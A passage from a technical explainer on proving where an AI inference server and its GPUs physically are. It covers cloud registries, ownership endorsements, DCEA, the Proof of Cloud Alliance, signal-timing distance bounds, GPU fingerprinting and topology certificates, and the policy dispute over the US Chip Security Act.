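In the garage example, the quote contains a hash of the garage server's key, so a statement signed with the cloud server's key doesn't match. If the operator alters the cloud server's host software to help with the deception, the register values change and the signing key stops working. Comparing measurements alone wouldn't be enough, because two machines with the same software produce the same values. The defence also depends on the approved host software offering its virtual TPM only to VMs on the same machine.

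For an ordinary rented VM, the cloud company runs the host software and the virtual TPM. The verifier can still compare the two sets of measurements, but it must trust the company for the link between them. Rezabek and colleagues call this guarantee weaker but still reasonable, because a cloud company that attacked its own servers would risk far more in lost business than it could gain.

The team also gives a mathematical proof that no observer could distinguish DCEA from an ideal protected environment that can truthfully report that it is in the cloud, even if an attacker controls the host. So if the verifier accepts the evidence, the trust domain and the TPM are on the same physical machine, which rules out combining evidence from two machines. The proof assumes that the hardware is sound, that nobody physically tampers with it, and that the cloud company certifies only TPMs in its own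 buildings, so it can't confirm that the company's certificate is true.

Rezabek and colleagues ran each operation 500 times and put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. That fits their figures for an ordinary cloud VM, with 0.3 seconds for the virtual TPM, 0.05 for the Intel quote and 0.2 for comparing measurements:

0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.55 seconds

The stronger bare-metal version would take longer. The physical TPM needed 0.55 seconds, and a quote on the team's local bare-metal server took about 1.1:

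0.55 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.85 seconds

Collecting the two pieces of evidence at the same time would reduce the delay to about 1.3 seconds. Either delay is small for a check at the start of a long job, but a user who wanted a check for every short prompt would notice it.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud companies the team surveyed, only Google offered everything DCEA needs for both ordinary VMs and bare-metal servers. AMD's processors lack the runtime registers that the comparison uses. Cloud companies may also hesitate to give customers access to the TPM, because it reveals details of how they run their machines.

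Those details can include the location, because a virtual TPM's certificates often contain the cloud region and zone. DCEA can therefore provide a place name signed by the cloud company, which Google's sample registry record lacks. Some customers would rather keep their region private. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that the trust domain could do the comparison itself and release only a yes or no, but then the verifier would not learn the region.

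### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

Google's registry, POE and DCEA all need the hosting company to cooperate. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain and confidential-computing companies, instead keeps its own register of machines. zkVerify (2025), a member that checks cryptographic proofs for blockchains, says the register is public and links hardware identifiers to the facilities that house the machines. Several members have to check and sign each entry.

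Members of the alliance held its first official attestation ceremony at Devconnect, a blockchain conference. The ceremony covered five machines hosted by OVH and Leaseweb. Members sent random challenges, verified the machines' Intel quotes as they arrived, and compared hashes of the results. This is good evidence that all the participants saw the same valid quotes, but it doesn't show where the machines were, because a machine can answer a challenge from anywhere. zkVerify lists audits and facility visits among the alliance's methods, but its account of the ceremony doesn't mention anyone visiting the machines, so an auditor should ask who saw each server and when.

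The alliance's *trust server* software applies the register to new quotes. It verifies each quote, extracts the PPID (or the chip identifier on an AMD machine), and checks it against lists of approved and blocked machines. If the machine passes, the software issues a signed token. A relying party that uses this token must trust both the members who approved the machine and whoever runs the software.

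The alliance plans three levels of assurance. At the first level, people verify that a hosting company controls a particular machine. The second level would add DCEA, and the third would monitor machines continuously. When the Ritual developer reviewed the project, only the first level was in operation.

The same review objected that people have to verify every processor individually, which won't scale to large fleets. It also objected that outsiders couldn't examine the evidence behind an entry because the register had no public search interface, although the alliance had promised a public log. Other critics see a conflict of interest, because some alliance members sell services that run on the machines they approve. They add that an approved identifier doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the machine before it reached the data centre or during maintenance.

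These are serious weaknesses for a customer who needs to keep secrets from the alliance's members. Still, the register doesn't depend on trusting a single company, and it can cover a small hosting company that has never heard of POE. The Ritual developer's company uses Phala's service, which relies on the alliance's checks.

### From the Xeon to the GPU

On an Intel server, all these records identify the processor's side of the machine. Google and the alliance use the PPID, Intel's endorsements use the PIID, and DCEA adds the server's TPM. None of them lists NVIDIA's GPUs, so a verifier has to infer the GPU's location:

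Google lists this Xeon in Iowa → the trust domain ran on this Xeon → the trust domain used this GPU → the GPU was in Iowa

The second arrow depends on the binding between the Intel and NVIDIA evidence. The last arrow holds only if the GPU was physically in the same server, which even an encrypted session with the driver doesn't prove.

Hosting companies could close part of this gap by keeping similar records for GPUs. For example, an inspector could note the identifying numbers of all eight GPUs in a server alongside its PPID. The owner would have to update the list whenever a technician replaced a GPU, because moving a GPU to another server doesn't change the Xeon's PPID or its entry in any register.

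A model that runs on two servers needs a location record for each. If one server is in North Carolina and the other is in Virginia, an accurate record for the first alone could still mislead readers about where the job ran.

### Testing "North Carolina"

EQTY Lab's claim names a state. The table shows what each kind of record could contribute, assuming the Intel evidence is genuine and the GPU is properly bound to it.

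| Record | Who vouches for it | What it would show about North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Google's registry and instance binding | Google | That Google assigns the machine to a region, which may or may not be in the state |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or a company acting for it | Who owns the machine, but not which state it is in |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through its TPM certificates | That the machine belongs to the company's data centres, and its region if the certificate names one |
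| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several members | That the members linked the machine to a facility, which has an address |

A zone name is useful only if the cloud company also publishes where the zone is. For example, a verifier has to check Google's list of regions to learn that "us-central1" is in Iowa. If such a list placed a zone in North Carolina, that would be enough evidence for most purposes, because the cloud company would have little to gain from giving a false location for one customer's server. But a customer who must know that the server is in a particular building would need a more precise record.

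An owner's name is much weaker evidence of where a machine is. If a hosting company has data centres in North Carolina and Virginia, an endorsement in its name fits a server in either state equally well. The endorsement does make it less likely that the server is in a garage, so it is more useful for assessing the risk of physical tampering than for checking which state the server is in.

A site inspection gives the most direct evidence. An inspector can record the address, the date and the server's rack. The inspector also has to confirm that this server is producing the quote, because a program on it could forward the nonce to a machine elsewhere. A simple test would be to disconnect the server from the network and request another quote at its console. The result would tie the PPID to an address on the day of the inspection.

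The strength of a record also depends on who made it. If EQTY Lab owned the server and issued its own endorsement, the signature would add little to the company's word. A record from an unrelated cloud company or a hired inspector would be much stronger evidence. DCEA, the alliance's first ceremony and Google's registry all appeared after Morrison's talk in May 2025, so EQTY Lab's evidence of location probably took some other form.

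### When the machine moves

Suppose an inspector visits a data centre in Charlotte, North Carolina, on 1 March and records a server's PPID. On 10 April, the owner moves the server to Virginia, where it runs a job for the hospital on 31 May. The Intel quote and the GPU's report are valid and the PPID hasn't changed, so every check passes, even though the register still lists the server in Charlotte.

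An honest cloud company would update its registry after the move, but the verifier can't tell whether it has. An ownership endorsement should remain valid if the same company still owns the server. The danger is that it also remains valid if somebody takes the server out of the company's control without resetting it. If that happened in July 2026 to the machine in Intel's sample, the endorsement would remain valid for almost five years. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe this as a gap in both POE and DCEA, since each gives a snapshot and relies on the company to keep its inventory accurate.

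DCEA wouldn't detect the truck either, because the Xeon, the TPM and the host software would all travel together. DCEA assumes that someone erases the sensitive keys when hardware leaves the protected building. An honest company can routinely do this when it retires servers, but an employee who steals a server won't erase its keys.

Shorter validity periods and repeated inspections limit how long a wrong record can last. With monthly inspections, for example, a server could be away for up to a month before anyone noticed, and an owner who knew the schedule could bring it back before the next one.

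Frequent attestation could help between visits. Moving a server from Charlotte to Virginia normally means switching it off for several hours. If the hospital receives a fresh quote with the same PPID every ten minutes from the inspection until the end of the job, it has good reason to think the server wasn't moved. A long gap might only mean routine maintenance, but it would justify another inspection. Even an unbroken series wouldn't rule out a stolen signing key, because someone with a copy could keep producing quotes from another building. To rule that out, the hospital would also need to measure how long the replies took to arrive.

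## Can signal timing show where the machine is?

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a machine a fresh random number and gets a valid signature back a few milliseconds later, the machine can't be more than a few hundred kilometres away. This evidence comes from a measurement, whereas registries and ownership endorsements depend on someone having recorded the right address. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how AI chips could answer such challenges from "landmark servers", whose locations the verifier already knows.

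### The distance bound

Suppose a landmark sends a nonce and receives the signed reply after time t. Let d be the distance to the machine, P the time the machine spends producing the signature, and v the speed of the signal. The signal covers at least 2d in the remaining time, so

2d ≤ v(t − P)

The landmark can't observe P. It can use p, the shortest time in which any machine could produce the signature. Since P is at least p,

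d ≤ v(t − p)/2

When v is 200 km per millisecond, each millisecond of t − p adds 100 km to the radius of the circle that must contain the machine.

The bound fails if p is too high, because a machine that signs faster than expected could be outside the circle. A cautious verifier can set p to zero and accept a larger circle. Radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so the verifier can also set v to 300 to make the bound hold for any kind of link, but this makes every radius 50 per cent larger.

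### Three landmarks around North Carolina

Suppose a server in Charlotte replies to landmarks in three neighbouring states, and signing takes at least 1 millisecond. The reply times below are invented but include some transit delay.

| Landmark | Distance to Charlotte | Reply time t | t − p | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond, Virginia | 400 km | 5.5 ms | 4.5 ms | 450 km |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 365 km | 5.2 ms | 4.2 ms | 420 km |
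| Charleston, South Carolina | 285 km | 4.4 ms | 3.4 ms | 340 km |

The machine must be inside all three circles, which overlap in an area about 200 km across. Virginia, Georgia and Tennessee are outside that area. If the owner had moved the server to Virginia, as in the earlier example, no reply could have reached Charleston in 4.4 milliseconds, because Virginia's southern border is about 420 km away. But Rock Hill, South Carolina, is inside all three circles, so the result doesn't prove that the machine is in North Carolina.

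If the verifier sets p to zero, the Charleston circle grows to 440 km and the overlap includes a strip of southern Virginia.

Proving the country is much easier. Charlotte is more than 700 km from the nearest foreign territory, so one landmark in the city could place the machine in the United States if t − p were at most 7 milliseconds. How hard it is to prove the state depends on the distance to the border. Raleigh is about 85 km from Virginia, so t − p from a landmark there would have to be below 0.85 milliseconds. Charlotte's city centre is about 15 km from South Carolina, so the limit there would be about 0.15 milliseconds.

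Identifying the building a machine is in requires much more precise timing. One microsecond corresponds to 100 metres, and ordinary internet equipment adds far more than a microsecond of delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the device could give very high precision. In practice, someone would have to install a trusted landmark in the data centre and make sure nobody moved it.

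### Late replies, relays and copied keys

An operator can always delay a reply, which increases t and makes the machine seem farther away. Making it seem nearer would require sending a signal faster than v or signing a nonce before it arrives. A short delay is therefore strong evidence that the key is nearby. A long delay could occur at any distance, so a verifier who needs proof that the machine is in North Carolina shouldn't accept a late reply.

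Practical systems often replace the physical limit with an estimate based on normal traffic, which weakens the guarantee. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline that builds on a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne, has the landmarks ping one another first. Because the distances between landmarks are known, these pings can be used to draw a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay and covers about 95 per cent of the measurements. The resulting circles are smaller, because real traffic usually takes longer than the physical minimum. But an operator with an unusually direct private line could return replies faster than the curve assumes, making a machine look closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list private fibre among the ways to evade the method and warn that someone who takes over a landmark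 can falsify its timings.

A fast, valid reply locates the private key that signed it. If the key can't leave the chip, the chip is there too. But someone with physical access to a GPU might extract the key, ship the GPU abroad, and leave behind a small computer that uses the key to reply to the landmarks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to prevent this by identifying the GPU from tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key.

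Their program makes threads on the GPU race to increment a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order differs between GPUs, even those of the same model. Each challenge includes a number that changes the race, so an operator can't reuse an old answer. In a test on 24 H200s, the program identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

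However, each run took about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey in the Charlotte example. An operator who made the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that overclocking or optimisation could save this much time. Their test is encouraging evidence that fingerprints can tell GPUs apart, but the fingerprints take too long to run to show where a GPU is.

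Even if the key hasn't been copied, the computation may run somewhere else. An operator could answer the landmarks from a genuine server in Charlotte and send the hospital's prompts to another in Virginia.

### What makes the circles too large

Internet traffic rarely follows a straight line. If messages between Charlotte and Charleston go through Atlanta in both directions, each one travels about 790 km instead of 285, and the radius grows to at least 790 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that some internet providers route domestic traffic through other countries. It recommends choosing landmarks with direct connections to the chip owner's provider.

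The last stretch of the network, near the user or the data centre, adds further delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a design for checking where websites are hosted, estimates this delay at about 5 milliseconds. An extra 5 milliseconds in a round trip would add 500 km to the radius. Temporary congestion is easier to deal with. It only slows messages, so a landmark can send about 20 challenges in a row and use the fastest reply.

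Slow signing has the same effect as a slow network. *AI compute governance: verifying AI chip location* estimates that a signature probably takes less than a millisecond, which corresponds to less than 100 km. Full attestation evidence takes much longer to produce, up to a second in the PAL\*M tests, and a 1 per cent variation in that second would correspond to 1,000 km. A better method is to attest a signing key once and then use it for quick replies.

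GPUs also don't normally connect directly to the internet, so the processor has to pass the challenge to the GPU and return its signed answer. This adds delay but needn't weaken the proof, as long as the processor can't produce the signature itself.

Precision also depends on the number of landmarks and where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that studies achieved errors below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and similar precision in the United States with 450. Those studies located ordinary computers, not GPUs. If all the landmarks are on one side of a machine, their circles overlap in a long strip, and the machine could be anywhere in it. With enough landmarks, the verifier can also tolerate a few that are faulty or dishonest.

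Most of these problems make a true claim about a machine's location harder to verify, without helping a distant machine pass the test. This is good for security, but it means a company may be unable to prove where its machine is.

### The H100 prototype and NVIDIA's service

A prototype of the method has run on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that its landmarks were servers rented from Google's Cloud Run service. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype a "rudimentary version". Neither account gives an error figure, so the prototype shows that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange but not how accurately the method can locate one. The rented servers suggest that a landmark network could be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop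 the firmware.

NVIDIA has built its own version. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that NVIDIA had demonstrated it privately but not released it. Customers could choose to install it as a software update. It would use the GPU's confidential-computing features, including attestation with the keys described earlier, and measure the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers.

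The feature was meant to show which country a chip was in. In the version of the story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, an NVIDIA official compared its precision to that of other internet-based services but gave no distance. The feature would come first to Blackwell chips, and NVIDIA was looking at options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

In May 2026, NVIDIA released Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors the health and configuration of a customer's GPUs. It matches the company's earlier description of the software that would include the location feature. It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation works only on the last two. It checks each GPU's firmware through NVIDIA's attestation service daily or on request. Customers can view their machines by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location.

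The launch post doesn't mention a delay-based location check. A compute zone reflects how the customer enrolled the machines, so it is more like a registry entry than a measurement. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, the software's attestation applies to systems that are *not* in confidential-computing mode. Fleet Intelligence therefore doesn't provide the missing location evidence for a confidential inference server. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described NVIDIA's delay-based feature as under development.

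### Topology certificates

Many rented GPUs don't give customers any attestation. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, designed a check for such GPUs that requires no NVIDIA key or special access to the machine. They assume the provider may substitute a different GPU, move the job, or lie about the location.

The customer runs a small program that measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different regions of memory. The times depend on the physical layout of the chip. Another program summarises them, adds network measurements, and hashes everything into a certificate. Anyone can then check the certificate without a GPU. Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs for three properties:

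- *Identity.* The pattern on an RTX 5090 barely changed during six hours at full load. The method could also tell this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 every time.
- *Type.* The B200's timings revealed its two joined dies, with a 30-cycle penalty for crossing between them. The H200 showed a split memory cache, and the older V100 showed no split.
- *Location.* Measuring devices around the world timed round trips to the rented machines.

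The location test uses the distance bound with p set to zero. In the first run, the rented machine in Sofia timed its own connections to 30 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The result ruled out cities such as Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik.

The researchers got much better results by measuring in the other direction, from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. For the B200, 169 devices responded. One reported an impossibly fast reply for its registered location, probably because the registration was wrong, so the researchers discarded it. The others placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km:

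200 × 0.79 / 2 = 79 km

For the V100, where the nearest device was farther away, the result was within 270 km. Both runs rejected all 11 false locations. These are good results for public equipment, though accuracy depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. They would usually be enough to identify the country and sometimes the state.

The evidence that the *GPU* was there is weaker. The devices timed replies from an open network port on the host, and the GPU took no part in them. Hashing the GPU's fingerprint and the network timings into one certificate shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that both came from the same machine. A host in one city could answer the network test while the original GPU ran the fingerprint program in another. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay because a substitute GPU would have a different pattern. The fingerprint would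 catch a substitute, but it would not catch this relay, which uses the original GPU.

The identity test also compared two different products, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder task of telling apart two GPUs of the same model. Without vendor keys, a customer can check that a GPU behaves like the advertised type, that it still matches an earlier fingerprint, and that the host's network address responds from roughly the right place. The certificate doesn't verify the firmware or keep the customer's data secret, and Alpay and Alpay consider vendor attestation stronger where it is available.

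### The dispute over mandatory checks

Most of the interest in locating AI chips comes from US export controls, which restrict sales to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill of that name, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. The bill, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so officials could tell whether someone had diverted them.

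Signal timing is only one way to comply with the Chip Security Act. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Secretary a year to impose the requirement and also allows periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or come at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

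Supporters argue that remote checks would let the United States sell more chips to friendly countries without losing track of them. The Action Fund says timing is precise to about 50 miles and needs only a software update. A recent criminal case shows the limits of visual inspection. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China, then showed inspectors dummies with copied serial-number stickers. A dummy can't sign a landmark's challenge, but timing works only once the chips are installed and online, so it can't detect a diversion in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using timing for routine monitoring and sending inspectors when a result looks suspicious.

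NVIDIA has publicly objected mainly to remote control. In Reber, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a built-in way to disable a GPU would help hackers and damage trust in US technology. Reber compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Reber accepts optional software that the user controls.

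A chip can sign a reply to a ping without having a kill switch, so the kill-switch argument doesn't count against timing by itself. The Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as *requiring* them. The worry has some basis, though, since *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failed checks, once the system had proved accurate and secure.

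The Action Fund also quotes Reber's statement that user-controlled software features "are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional" at the start. That word is central to the disagreement because a customer can decline NVIDIA's monitoring software, but a legal requirement would remove that choice, even if the code were identical.

The two sides also disagree about feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond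 to requests for comment. His account, the H100 prototype and NVIDIA's own demonstrations make it hard to argue that timing can't work at all, but how well it would work across hundreds of thousands of chips is still unknown.

Chinese regulators, by contrast, worry that the chips can already do too much. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator believed NVIDIA's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The regulator attributed this to unnamed American experts. NVIDIA denies the claim. When its location software became public that December, NVIDIA said that data flowed only from the customer to NVIDIA's servers and that it had no way to disable a GPU, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia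 Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

Customers can check what open-source monitoring software sends, but the GPU's firmware is still closed-source. A mandatory US location check would probably deepen the regulators' suspicion even if it were technically harmless. Opponents argue that the check could push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the text included the Act and still needed final votes in both chambers. Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds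 AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

### A chip's country and the place of one answer

The Chip Security Act would not help prove that a computation ran in North Carolina. The version Rehman quotes covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. More importantly, export control requires different evidence than a claim about one inference does.

| | Export control | One inference |
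|---|---|---|
| What to locate | The GPU | Every chip that did the work |
| Precision | Usually a country | The place named in the claim |
| When to check | Regularly, for as long as the controls apply | Around the time of the job |
| A late or missing reply | A reason to investigate | A gap in the evidence |

An export official can learn a lot from an imprecise test. If a GPU in Malaysia responds promptly every week and then stops, the official can ask the owner about it or send an inspector. The official doesn't need to know which model the GPU was running. But a prompt reply from last week or from a different server doesn't show where the hospital's answer was computed.

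The hospital could show where the answer was computed by using the signing key that the trust domain creates and identifies in its Intel quote. Landmarks would send challenges just before and just after the job, and the trust domain would sign its replies and the record of the answer with that key. If the job took ten minutes and the timing of both sets of replies was consistent only with North Carolina, nobody could have driven the server to Virginia and back in between. The hospital would also need assurance that software couldn't move the running trust domain and its key to another server. The landmarks would have to sign the times they measured for an auditor to use the record a year later, and the auditor would have to trust whoever ran the landmarks.

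This would locate the Xeon, but the GPU could still be elsewhere. The GPU would need its own timed reply, signed with a key that the same record identifies. Timing can remove the need to trust a written address, but it still depends on the chips' keys staying secret.
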